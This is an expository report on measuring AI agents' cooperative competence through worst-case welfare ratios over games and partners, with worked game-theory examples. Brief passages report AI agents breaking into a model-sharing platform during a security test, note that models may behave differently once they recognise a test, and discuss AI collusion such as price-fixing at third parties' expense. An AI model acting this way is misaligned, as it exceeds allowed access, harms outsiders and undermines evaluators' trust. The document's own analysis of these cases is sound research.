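# Worst-case welfare guarantees as a measure of cooperation with unknown partners in unknown games

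## The question and the notions it needs

Cooperative competence is an agent's ability to bring about good results for everyone involved when it deals with others. The agent may be a person, a firm or a piece of software. This ability is hard to measure because the results also depend on the other parties and on what the situation allows. One way to address this is to specify a range of situations and a range of partners, and define competence by how well everyone is guaranteed to fare even in the worst combination of the two.

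Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, ask whether a self-driving car could communicate well enough with another brand's software for the two to travel safely in a close convoy. Suppose two such cars, made by competitors that have agreed on nothing beforehand, meet on a motorway. Neither car has encountered the other's software, and no engineer has given either one a description of this stretch of road in this weather. The convoy may fail even if each car drives very well alone.

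Individual skill does not seem to be enough for good cooperation. *CooperBench* (January 2026) reported a "curse of coordination", in which AI coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. More encouragingly, the learning algorithm in *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall et al., 2017) cooperated with people and other machines about as well as people do, in scenarios its designers had not anticipated. But both findings concern only the partners and tasks that the researchers tested, whereas a guarantee would also cover untested ones within its stated range.

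Worst-case guarantees have long been known for two-player games of pure conflict. In chess or two-player poker, a player has a strategy that secures at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. But Dafoe and colleagues point out that such games offer the players nothing to cooperate about. It is much less clear whether comparable guarantees exist in games where the players' interests partly coincide.

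### One small game

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a number, called a payoff, for every combination of actions. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) uses this definition and defines welfare as the sum of the players' payoffs, which is also the default in this report.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit in an introductory course, uses a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends must each choose a concert without talking to each other. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but both would rather go together than split up. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the friend who prefers Bach.

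| | Second friend: Bach | Second friend: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First friend: Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First friend: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Two carmakers with rival convoy protocols are in a similar position. Each wants both cars to use its own protocol, but both carmakers would rather share either protocol than have a mismatch.

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most given how the partner behaves. If the second friend is certain to choose Bach, the first friend's best response is Bach. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The game has an equilibrium where both friends choose Bach and another where both choose Stravinsky, each with welfare 3, the most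 this game allows. These are equally workable conventions, but either one helps only if both players follow it.

In a third equilibrium, each friend chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3. The first friend's expected payoff is then 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from Bach and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from Stravinsky, so switching gains nothing. The same holds for the second friend. They end up at the same concert with probability only 4/9, and expected welfare is 4/3 out of a possible 3. Two perfectly rational players can therefore get less than half of the available welfare.

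In a repeated game, the players play the same game over several rounds, and a strategy can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose the friends play ten rounds and each copies the other's previous choice, a rule that sounds accommodating. If the first starts with Bach and the second with Stravinsky, they both switch every round and never choose the same concert, so total welfare is zero.

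The usual measure of how badly the first friend did is external regret, the shortfall against the best single action in hindsight, holding the partner's past moves fixed. The second friend chose Bach in five of the ten rounds, so constant Bach would have earned 5 × 2 = 10. The first friend earned nothing, so the external regret is 10. This figure leaves out how the partner would have reacted. A second friend who copies the first would have switched to Bach from round two onwards, and constant Bach would have earned 9 × 2 = 18.

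Low external regret does not guarantee good cooperation either. At the poor equilibrium above, neither friend has any external regret on average, since both actions earn the same against the other's mixture, but together they get less than half of the possible welfare.

### How people have described cooperative competence

Dafoe and colleagues treat problems of cooperation as cases where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. They sort the relevant capabilities into four groups: understanding other agents' beliefs and incentives, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms or legal systems. They also warn that agents can use the same skills to exclude or coerce people. This classification is a useful guide to what a developer might work on, but it does not provide a measure of cooperation because it does not specify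 how much skill at communication makes up for an inability to commit.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity whose trustees include Dafoe, describes cooperative intelligence as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, but says researchers still have to "fully conceptualise and define" them. In its course, the foundation calls a formal definition "tricky" and asks students to attempt one. It made evaluating cooperation-relevant capabilities a high funding priority in *Research Grants 2025* (2025).

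A member of its staff, in the post *Cooperative AI*, reports finding many versions of the concept in use and provisionally defines an agent as cooperatively intelligent if it can reach its own goals while also raising social welfare, across a broad range of settings and partners. This definition contains most of what a formal one needs, but it leaves open how wide the range should be and how to combine a good result in one case with a bad result in another.

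The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* distinguishes capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. Any score based on achieved welfare mixes the two. An agent that could have joined its friend at the concert but preferred to hold out for Bach gets the same score as one that never worked out where its friend was going.

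In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli questions whether scoring behaviour in games is the right approach. Tilli argues that simple games are too unlike real settings for the results to carry over, while in complicated games it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Famous games are probably in language models' training data, and the models may also behave differently once they recognise a test. Tilli would rather measure separate properties, such as trustworthiness or the ability to model others, and study how each affects outcomes.

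These are serious objections to drawing conclusions from a few rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They are weaker objections to defining competence by outcomes, because Tilli's plan also needs an outcome measure. We can't learn whether trustworthiness helps without first deciding what counts as a good result. Tilli grants that simulated scenarios could test whether the properties predict outcomes as expected.

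### Intelligence as an average over environments

There is a well-known precedent for defining an ability by performance across many situations. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

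Here π is the agent and μ an environment. E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and it can do nothing in the rest. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because K is not computable.

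Legg and Hutter illustrate the effect of the averaging with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and offers them one by one. The player keeps each note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. They conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward the choice most likely to succeed given what the player knows, even if it sometimes ends in disaster.

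Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging decisions across many environments but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. In their account of decision theory, an agent should discard any action that another action matches or beats in every possible state of the world, but there is no single best rule for choosing among the remaining actions.

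A further difficulty for cooperation is that the formula has no separate place for partners, so they can only be part of the environment. In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) observe that an environment generated at random will almost never contain anything resembling social behaviour. They therefore separate partners from the environment. Their measure of social intelligence takes a weighted average over the other agents who might fill the remaining places in an environment, then another over environments and the positions within them. They stress that the result depends on the choice of agents, environments and weights.

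They average the tested agent's own reward, and they say explicitly that an agent which is generous or sociable but performs poorly does not count as socially intelligent. In Bach or Stravinsky, this favours a player who gets every partner to go to Bach, for a payoff of 2, over one who goes along with Stravinsky for a payoff of 1, although welfare is 3 in both cases. That may be a fair account of social intelligence, but it is not quite cooperative competence.

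Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They too extend Legg and Hutter's idea from many environments to many co-players, and they separate the rules of a scenario from the population of agents in it. They restrict attention to scenarios where an agent does well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain.

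### The candidate definition

The worst-case definition keeps the two ranges and makes two changes. Welfare replaces the agent's own reward, and the lowest result replaces the average, so that a high score is a promise about every case in the range:

$$C(\pi)=\min_{G\in\mathcal{G}}\;\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{P}}\;\frac{W(G,\pi,\rho)}{B(G,\rho)}$$

𝒢 is a class of games and 𝒫 a class of partners. W is the welfare that results when agent π plays game G with partner ρ, and B is the benchmark level of welfare to which W is compared. A score of 0.8 means that the players together obtain at least 80% of the benchmark in every game in 𝒢 with every partner in 𝒫.

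Suppose the only game is Bach or Stravinsky, played once, with a benchmark of 3, and there are two possible partners, one who always chooses Bach and one who always chooses Stravinsky. An agent that always chooses Bach reaches the benchmark with the first partner but gets nothing with the second, so its score is 0. An agent that tosses a coin has expected welfare 1.5 with either partner, so its score is 1/2. No agent can do better in a single round, because raising the chance of matching one partner lowers the chance of matching the other by the same amount.

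Over ten rounds, an agent can learn from its partner's moves. If it opens with Bach and then copies its partner's last move, it misses at most the first round with these two partners and scores 0.9. Adding a third partner, a copier who opens with Stravinsky, lowers the score to 0, because the agent and the copier swap moves every round and never match. The agent does better if it stays after a match and tosses a coin after a mismatch to decide whether to stay or switch. Each mismatch with any of the three partners then has an even chance of being the last, so the expected number of missed rounds is just under two and the score is about 0.8.

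So the definition distinguishes between agents, and in this case it also points to a better design. It leaves four things unspecified, and the score can vary widely with each.

The first thing to define is the class of games. If two players have two actions each and only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest, according to Dafoe and colleagues. The class should not include every conceivable game. In some games, an agent can press only one of a hundred unmarked buttons, and only one button rewards both players. If the class includes every placement of the good button, no agent can guarantee more than a hundredth of the benchmark. A few games like this, or like the one with the banknotes, need not change an average much, but they would lower the minimum.

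The class of partners raises a similar problem, as the copier showed. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every partner that adapts, even when some fixed strategy would be certain to win the partner's cooperation. The class must therefore exclude some partners, and any such restriction must be justified.

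An agent's score also depends on the benchmark. Suppose the partner chooses by coin toss every round. Nobody can meet such a partner more than half the time on average, so every agent scores at most 1/2 relative to the best welfare in the game, but 1 relative to the best anyone could achieve with this partner. The first score measures how well the pair did, while the second is arguably fairer to the agent.

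The last notion needed is a welfare function. If welfare is the sum of payoffs, always going to Bach is as good as taking turns. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) gives an alternative called Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. If both would get zero, always going to Bach gives 2 × 1 = 2 and taking turns gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so taking turns scores higher. Smith and colleagues avoid comparing one player's welfare with another's, and instead count how many agents in a scenario play cooperative strategies.

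Three areas of research already use guarantees or tests of roughly this kind, though they evaluate different things. Research on the price of anarchy evaluates a game's equilibria by dividing welfare at the worst equilibrium by the best possible welfare, which gives 4/9 in Bach or Stravinsky. Robust and prior-free mechanism design evaluates rules, such as those of an auction, by how well they work without assumptions about how likely participants are to have particular preferences. Work on ad hoc teamwork evaluates a single agent by placing it with teammates it has never met.

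## Whose welfare counts, and how to compare it between games

The sum of the players' payoffs is one reasonable measure of welfare among several. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky to show that the choice of measure matters. If both players go to Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they split up, both get nothing.

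Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs. Egalitarian welfare is the payoff of the worst-off player. Nash welfare is the product of the players' gains over what each gets if they split up, which here is zero.

| | Expected payoffs | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both go to Bach** | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Both go to Stravinsky** | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Both follow one coin toss** | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

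The sum is highest at Bach, the lowest payoff is highest at Stravinsky, and the product is highest when the friends let a coin decide. The coin toss gives the highest product only if we multiply expected payoffs. Multiplying the payoffs after the toss and then averaging would give 4, no better than either concert. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) multiply expected payoffs in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* because the players judge gambles by their expected payoffs.

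Impartiality limits the choice of welfare function. Suppose one equilibrium gives the two players 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. Stastny and colleagues point out that no impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which, would favour the second. Such a function treats 1 and 11 the same as 11 and 1, and both players do better with 15 and 10 than with 11 and 1.

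Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a weaker criterion that avoids choosing a welfare function: learning agents should reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. That is a sensible minimum, but the outcome with payoffs 1 and 11 also meets it, and a pass-or-fail criterion cannot express a guarantee of 80%.

### Why payoffs have no common scale

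In standard game theory, a player's payoffs represent how that player ranks outcomes and gambles between outcomes. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, preserves these rankings, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves which day was warmer. It also leaves best responses and equilibria unchanged. Each player's payoffs therefore have their own unit and zero, and the theory gives no basis for equating one player's gain of 1 with another's.

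In an example by Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, tripling one player's payoffs changes the price of anarchy. The following Prisoner's Dilemma reproduces their figures. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Its welfare is 4 out of a possible 6, or 2/3.

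After the first player's numbers triple, both players still defect, and the sum at the equilibrium is 6 + 2 = 8. But the highest sum now comes from the first player defecting while the second cooperates (12 + 1 = 13), rather than from mutual cooperation (9 + 3 = 12). The price of anarchy falls to 8/13, and betrayal becomes the ideal outcome, only because the first player's units changed. With Nash welfare, the ratio is 4/9 before the change and 12/27 after, which are equal.

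*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) collects older results from social choice theory that link the welfare function to what an evaluator can compare. The results assume that an outcome better for everyone ranks higher, and that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on their payoffs.

| What the evaluator can compare between players | Welfare function that follows |
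|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Lowest payoff, given a further equity condition |
| Sizes of gains and losses, but not levels | Sum, possibly weighted |
| Both levels and gains | Average, adjusted for inequality |
| Nothing | None that treats players equally |

To explain the last row, suppose a rule lets the first player's gain outweigh the second player's loss in one case. Rescaling can turn that gain and loss into any other gain and loss, and the ranking must not change. Any gain to the first player therefore outweighs any loss to the second, which makes the first player a dictator.

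Nash welfare avoids this result by using the same reference outcome in every comparison. The evaluator can then say that a player's gain over the reference has doubled or halved, which is true in any unit.

### Adding 100 to both sides

Different games have no common zero either, so any score that divides welfare by a benchmark depends on where each game's zero is set. Suppose the players reach welfare 1 where 2 was possible, for a score of 0.5. If both figures also included 100 in savings that the players keep whatever happens, the score would be 101/102, or about 0.99, for the same choices. Subtracting 1 from both original figures would give a score of 0. A minimum over many games is especially vulnerable, because one game whose zero happens to produce a low score can determine the whole result.

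Differences in units between games are less of a problem. If welfare is measured in minutes in one game and in euros in another, dividing it by each game's benchmark removes the unit, provided that all players within a game use the same one.

Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, find the same distortion in traffic models. All drivers must take the same access road before choosing between two routes. Including the access road in the model adds the same cost to every journey, which brings the ratio of total costs closer to 1 without changing which route anyone takes.

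Rescaling each player's payoffs by the range between their best and worst outcomes can make the ranking of two plans depend on a third. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two players face costs of 2 and 4 under plan x, 4 and 2 under plan y, and 3 each under plan z. Both players' ranges are 2, so x and y tie. If only the costs of z change, to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6, and x beats y with a total rescaled cost of 4/3 against 5/3.

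### Measuring from the point of withdrawal

The two papers on the invariant price of anarchy instead subtract a reference payoff from each player's result before combining the results:

$$\frac{W\big(u_1(s)-r_1,\dots,u_n(s)-r_n\big)}{\max_{s'}W\big(u_1(s')-r_1,\dots,u_n(s')-r_n\big)}$$

Here s is the outcome that the players reach, u is a player's payoff, and r is the payoff at which that player would rather withdraw. The player's surplus is u − r. For the price of anarchy, s is the worst equilibrium. Counting everyone's savings as part of their payoffs raises r as much as u, so the score in the example stays at (101 − 100)/(102 − 100) = 0.5.

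Subtracting r removes the arbitrary zero but not the arbitrary unit, so summing surpluses still requires a unit that the players share, while multiplying them does not. In the traffic paper, Shilov and colleagues compare a toll of 4 with no toll in a small network with two travellers. Whether the toll helps depends on which comparisons between travellers the planner accepts. As a share of the best possible surplus, the summed result falls from 94.8% without the toll to 92.1% with it, the product rises from 88.2% to 94.6%, and the lowest surplus stays at 87.5%.

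The repair also requires knowing every player's withdrawal point, and the score can be very sensitive to it. In the original Bach or Stravinsky, the poor equilibrium gives a total payoff of 4/3 out of a possible 3, for a score of 4/9. If each friend could instead spend the evening at home for a payoff of 1/2, the total surplus would be only 1/3 out of a possible 2, and the score would drop to 1/6.

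Overestimating the cost at which players would withdraw hides failure instead. In a case study of Zurich, Shilov and colleagues assume that travellers have no convenient alternative and would therefore accept a very high cost before staying at home. But as with the added 100, a higher withdrawal point brings the score closer to 1 for the same outcome. If the players' total cost is 10 where 9 was possible, a combined withdrawal point of 20 gives 10/11, or 0.91, while one of 110 gives 100/101, or 0.99.

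Asking the players about their preferences may not help. Hall and colleagues note that people may misreport their preferences when the outcome depends on the report. Under Nash welfare, a player who claims to have a better alternative gets a larger share.

The June 2026 paper by Shilov and colleagues uses a fixed baseline outcome in which nobody gets anything, and requires every player to have a positive surplus in every other outcome. Even Bach or Stravinsky fails this condition, because the friends can miss each other in two ways and both are worth nothing. Measuring from a baseline seems most convincing where the alternative to cooperating is obvious and measurable. Two cars that fail to form a convoy can drive separately, and engineers can measure the fuel and time this takes.

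### When the partners disagree about welfare

Developers may also build a welfare function into their agents, and two developers may choose different ones. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. In the lopsided concert game, an agent that maximises the sum of payoffs goes to Bach, while one that maximises the lowest payoff goes to Stravinsky. Both aims are defensible, but because the agents go to different concerts, they both get nothing, which is the worst outcome by either standard.

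The researchers tested this in a grid game where a red and a blue agent collect coins. The agents can take a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together. Always taking these coins together maximises the sum of the agents' payoffs but benefits one agent more. Each agent can also take certain coins of its own colour by itself, and under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged agent is occasionally allowed to do this.

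Each agent learned to maximise the welfare function it was given and to punish a partner that seemed to defect. A score of 0 meant that cooperation had broken down completely, and 1 meant the best possible result by at least one of the two welfare functions.

Two sum-maximisers scored 0.82 together, and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement but 0.92 with the roles swapped. The researchers observed that agents sometimes mistook a partner pursuing a different impartial welfare function for a defector and punished it. This probably explains the low score, and swapping the roles may have given the agents less to punish.

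As a remedy, they propose a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In their version, the agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner appears to be following a different function on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions. In the arrangement that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 or 0.91 when one agent adapted, depending on which one, and to 0.91 when both did.

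A worst-case score also depends less on the evaluator's choice of welfare function when the agent adapts to its partner. Suppose an agent in the lopsided concert game may meet a partner who insists on Bach or one who insists on Stravinsky. If the agent learns to go along with either, it eventually gets at least 80% of the best sum, 50% of the best lowest payoff and 89% of the best product. If it insists on one concert, it gets zero by all three measures when it meets a partner who insists on the other.

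But flexible agents can be exploited. An agent that accepts both welfare functions ends up serving whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. In the concert game, the first friend gets 4 by holding out for Bach and 2 by giving way, so a developer who cares only about its own customer has a reason to build a stubborn agent. The sum does not measure the flexible agent's loss, because it ignores who gave way. Baumann wants agents to resist exploitation without cooperation breaking down over different ideas of fairness, and warns that one agent may consider an outcome fair when another considers it exploitation.

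### People outside the game

All of these welfare functions cover only the people whose payoffs the evaluator includes. Suppose two sellers can make a product for 2 per unit, and four buyers each want one unit and would pay at most 10, 8, 7 and 4. If competition keeps the price at 3, all four buy, the sellers earn 4 in total, and the buyers gain 17. If the sellers agree on a price of 7, only three buy, the sellers earn 15, and the buyers gain 4.

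If only the sellers' welfare counts, colluding scores 15/15 = 1 and competing scores 4/15, about 0.27, so a price-fixing agent gets the top score for cooperation. If the buyers' welfare counts too, competing scores 21/21 = 1 and colluding scores 19/21, about 0.90.

Even then the penalty is small, because most of what the buyers lose goes to the sellers, and the sum falls only by the gains from the lost fourth sale. Egalitarian and Nash welfare are both zero under collusion, because the fourth buyer gains nothing.

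*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition of collusion as a coordinated departure from rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense. This is hard to apply to an unfamiliar game with no written rules. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a definition that requires neither secrecy nor intent, under which agents collude if they act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense. That may be too broad, since two firms that develop a cheaper product together also gain at a rival's expense, while their customers may gain more than the rival loses. A welfare total that includes the firms, the rival and the customers can distinguish this from price-fixing.

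The victim may also be outside the game. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into a platform for sharing AI models. The same paper notes that the incident left no agent worse off. Those harmed were outside the group of agents. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) lists competitors, consumers and society at large among those whom collusion may harm.

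A worst-case definition therefore needs to list the people whose welfare counts separately from the players, because the two groups may differ. In the convoy example, the people counted might include drivers who cannot reach their exit because the two cars leave no gap. These bystanders have no withdrawal point, because they never chose to take part. One could measure their gains and losses against what would have happened without the convoy, but some of them would then have a negative surplus, and Nash welfare requires everyone's surplus to be positive.

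## Worst case, average or regret: how to turn many results into one score

An agent that plays many games with many partners produces many welfare figures, which a single score must combine. The candidate definition uses only the lowest ratio of welfare to benchmark. Decision theory has several other rules, and different rules can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

### Four rules and one table

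Suppose an agent may face three situations, each made up of one game and one partner. Its developer can give it policy P or policy Q, with these results:

| | Situation A | Situation B | Situation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best attainable welfare** | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| **Policy P** | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| **Policy Q** | 9 | 9 | 0.9 |

Maximin chooses the policy whose lowest welfare is highest. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far the policy's welfare falls below the best attainable in a given situation. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, trace maximin to the statistician Abraham Wald and minimax regret to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage.

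The ratio rule divides welfare by the same benchmark and compares the lowest results. Computer scientists call this the competitive ratio. *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2000) studies it alongside maximin and minimax regret. None of these three rules uses probabilities. The Bayesian rule compares average welfare under a prior, which assigns each situation a probability before the agent has seen any evidence.

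| Rule | Policy P | Policy Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest welfare (maximin)** | 1 | 0.9 | P |
| **Largest regret** | 4 | 1 | Q |
| **Lowest ratio to the benchmark** | 0.6 | 0.9 | Q |
| **Average, all situations equally likely** | 4.33 | 6.3 | Q |

P scores 0.1 higher in situation C and 3 lower in both A and B. Its average score is higher only if the probability of C exceeds 30/31, or about 97%.

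Regret and the ratio agree here, but they often disagree. Suppose an agent gets 990 out of 1,000 in one game and 1 out of 10 in another. Its largest regret is 10, from the game it played almost perfectly, while its lowest ratio is 0.1, from the game it played badly. Since payoffs in different games have no common unit, the ratio seems the safer choice for a class of many games. However, the ratio exaggerates losses when very little is at stake. An agent that gets 0 where 0.01 was possible has a ratio of 0, even though it lost almost nothing.

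### When nothing the agent does can help

Suppose there is also a situation D in which every policy gets 0. The lowest welfare of every policy is now 0, so maximin ranks P, Q and a policy of doing nothing as equals. The largest regrets stay at 4 and 1, because every policy matches the benchmark of 0 in D. The averages drop to 3.25 and 4.725, with Q still ahead. The ratio in D is 0/0, which is undefined, so the evaluator has to leave D out when scoring by ratio.

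A nearly hopeless situation may be a bigger problem for a worst-case score than a hopeless one, because it decides the ranking instead of producing a tie. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes this problem in energy planning. If Britain converts its home heating to hydrogen, it will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure however many power stations it builds. Under a worst-case cost rule, that unrelated cost could determine how many power stations to build. Using regret removes the hydrogen cost, because every option includes it.

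Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios, and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Choosing the lowest worst-case cost gave an average cost of 0.3429, and minimax regret gave 0.3286. Always choosing the option with the lowest average cost gives 0.325, the lowest possible figure. Minimax regret therefore loses very little in these problems by ignoring the probabilities.

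Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, raised a different objection, that maximin can make evidence worthless. A person must decide whether to replace a ladder that might be defective. Replacing it means a loss of 1 whether or not it is defective. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin the person must replace it, however many tests suggest that it is sound, because if the ladder is defective, any plan that sometimes leads to using it has an expected loss of more than 1.

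Under minimax regret, a test can change the decision. Replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. If a test is wrong one time in ten, following it has an expected regret of 0.9 when the ladder is defective and 0.2 when it is sound. The larger of these is still below the regret of 2 that always replacing the ladder has when it is sound. The opening rounds with a new partner are a test of this kind, and a good cooperator should be able to act on them. Savage adds that the two rules coincide in the problems Wald regarded as typical.

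### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor compared rules by listing properties that a good rule should have. His *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) treats a decision without probabilities as a game whose other player, nature, has no aims. A version of the study appeared in a 1954 book, *Decision Processes*. Suppes (1955) reported in a review of that book that Milnor showed that none of four well-known rules has all the properties. The four were maximin, minimax regret, the equally weighted average, and Leonid Hurwicz's mixture of each option's best and worst results.

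Three of the properties separate the rules in the table above. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, gives plain versions of them:

| | New options never reorder the old ones | A bonus for every policy in one situation changes nothing | Copying a situation changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximin** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Minimax regret** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Equally weighted average** | Yes | Yes | No |

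Maximin fails on bonuses because adding the same amount to both policies' results in one situation can reverse their ranking. If P and Q each receive 10 extra in situation C, their lowest results become 6 and 9, so Q now ranks above P even though the difference between them in C hasn't changed.

Adding copies of a test case can change which option wins on average. If the evaluator lists 61 versions of C that differ only in name, P's total is 73 and Q's is 72.9, so P wins. Test suites can easily contain many variants of one scenario, so this is a practical problem for anyone who simply averages over test cases. A stated prior avoids it, because the copies then share the probability of the original.

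No rule that treats all situations alike can have all three properties. If bonuses don't matter, a rule can depend only on regrets. Changing what a third option achieves in one situation can then raise or lower the regrets of the other two by the same amount. If third options don't matter either, the ranking of those two must stay the same after every such change. Anderson and Zachary prove that, among continuous rules that never reward extra regret, only weighted averages meet this requirement. Treating all situations alike makes the weights equal, and an equally weighted average is sensitive to copies of a situation.

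Milnor also showed which properties single out maximin. In Puppe and Schlag's outline of the proof, the first step is to show that only an option's highest and lowest results can matter. The options (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) therefore tie. A further axiom requires an even chance between two tied options to be at least as good as either. That even chance gives (0, 5, 5) in expectation, so lowering the highest result from 10 to 5 makes the option no worse. Repeating the step brings the highest result as close to 0 as one likes, so only the lowest result matters.

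Each axiom looks harmless, but Puppe and Schlag found that the proof works only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different situations overlap. Suppose one situation can yield only 0 or 1, while another yields 10, 20 or 25. Maximin ranks (1, 10) above (0, 20). A rule that ignores the first situation reverses that ranking and satisfies the same axioms. A hopeless situation, where the only possible payoff is 0, never has the required overlap, so the axioms give no reason to let it decide the score.

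### The case for the worst case

People usually defend worst-case rules by pointing out that nobody has a trustworthy prior. Anderson and Zachary say there seems to be no reasonable way to put probabilities on how much of Britain's heating will use hydrogen in 2040. The same is true of the software that a car's future partners will run, since much of it does not exist yet.

John Harsanyi thought that giving up probabilities was no solution. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which would mean taking a flight that might crash. Maximin requires the New Yorker to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi argues that people who follow maximin act as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly certain,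 and are responsible for that assumption even if they never state it. By this standard, a developer who picks P over Q in the table is assuming odds of more than 30 to 1 in favour of situation C.

He was criticizing John Rawls, who had used maximin to choose principles of justice for a society whose members do not know what position they will occupy. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither had simply made a mistake in decision theory. This may defend Rawls's theory of justice against the criticism, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between P and Q.

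Harsanyi's reading of maximin as a hidden probability has exceptions. In an example by Anderson and Zachary, three options have costs of (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 2) and (5, 0, 0) across three scenarios. The first has the lowest worst-case cost, but no set of probabilities gives it the lowest average cost. The example is still a weak defence of the worst-case choice, because tossing a coin between the other two options has expected costs of (2.5, 2.5, 1), which are lower than the first option's in every scenario.

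A related objection is that the evaluator still makes an arbitrary choice, of scenarios rather than probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a planner can adjust *n* quantities continuously, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the worst-case solution, under some conditions on the shape of the costs. In one round of Bach or Stravinsky, an agent can adjust only its probability of choosing Bach, and two partners who insist on different concerts are enough to make a coin toss its best worst-case strategy. That strategy stays the same if the evaluator adds a thousand partners who mix the two concerts, but may change completely if the evaluator removes one of the original two.

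Probabilities are also less useful when partners respond to the agent's weaknesses. Suppose a flaw in the convoy software lets another car push in ahead and save a minute. At first, perhaps one partner in a thousand finds it by chance. Once a rival carmaker finds the flaw, every car it sells can exploit it. Harsanyi's example has little bearing on this case, because booking a seat does not make the New Yorker's plane more likely to crash.

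But a partner who exploits a weakness usually wants to gain something. In chess, the opponent's best result is the agent's worst, so preparing for the worst case is the same as preparing for a clever opponent. In Bach or Stravinsky, a partner exploits a flexible friend by always insisting on its own concert, and welfare is still 3. To reduce welfare to 0, the partner would have to avoid the friend and get nothing itself. The risk of exploitation therefore supports taking the minimum over partners who do well for themselves, a much smaller class than all conceivable partners.

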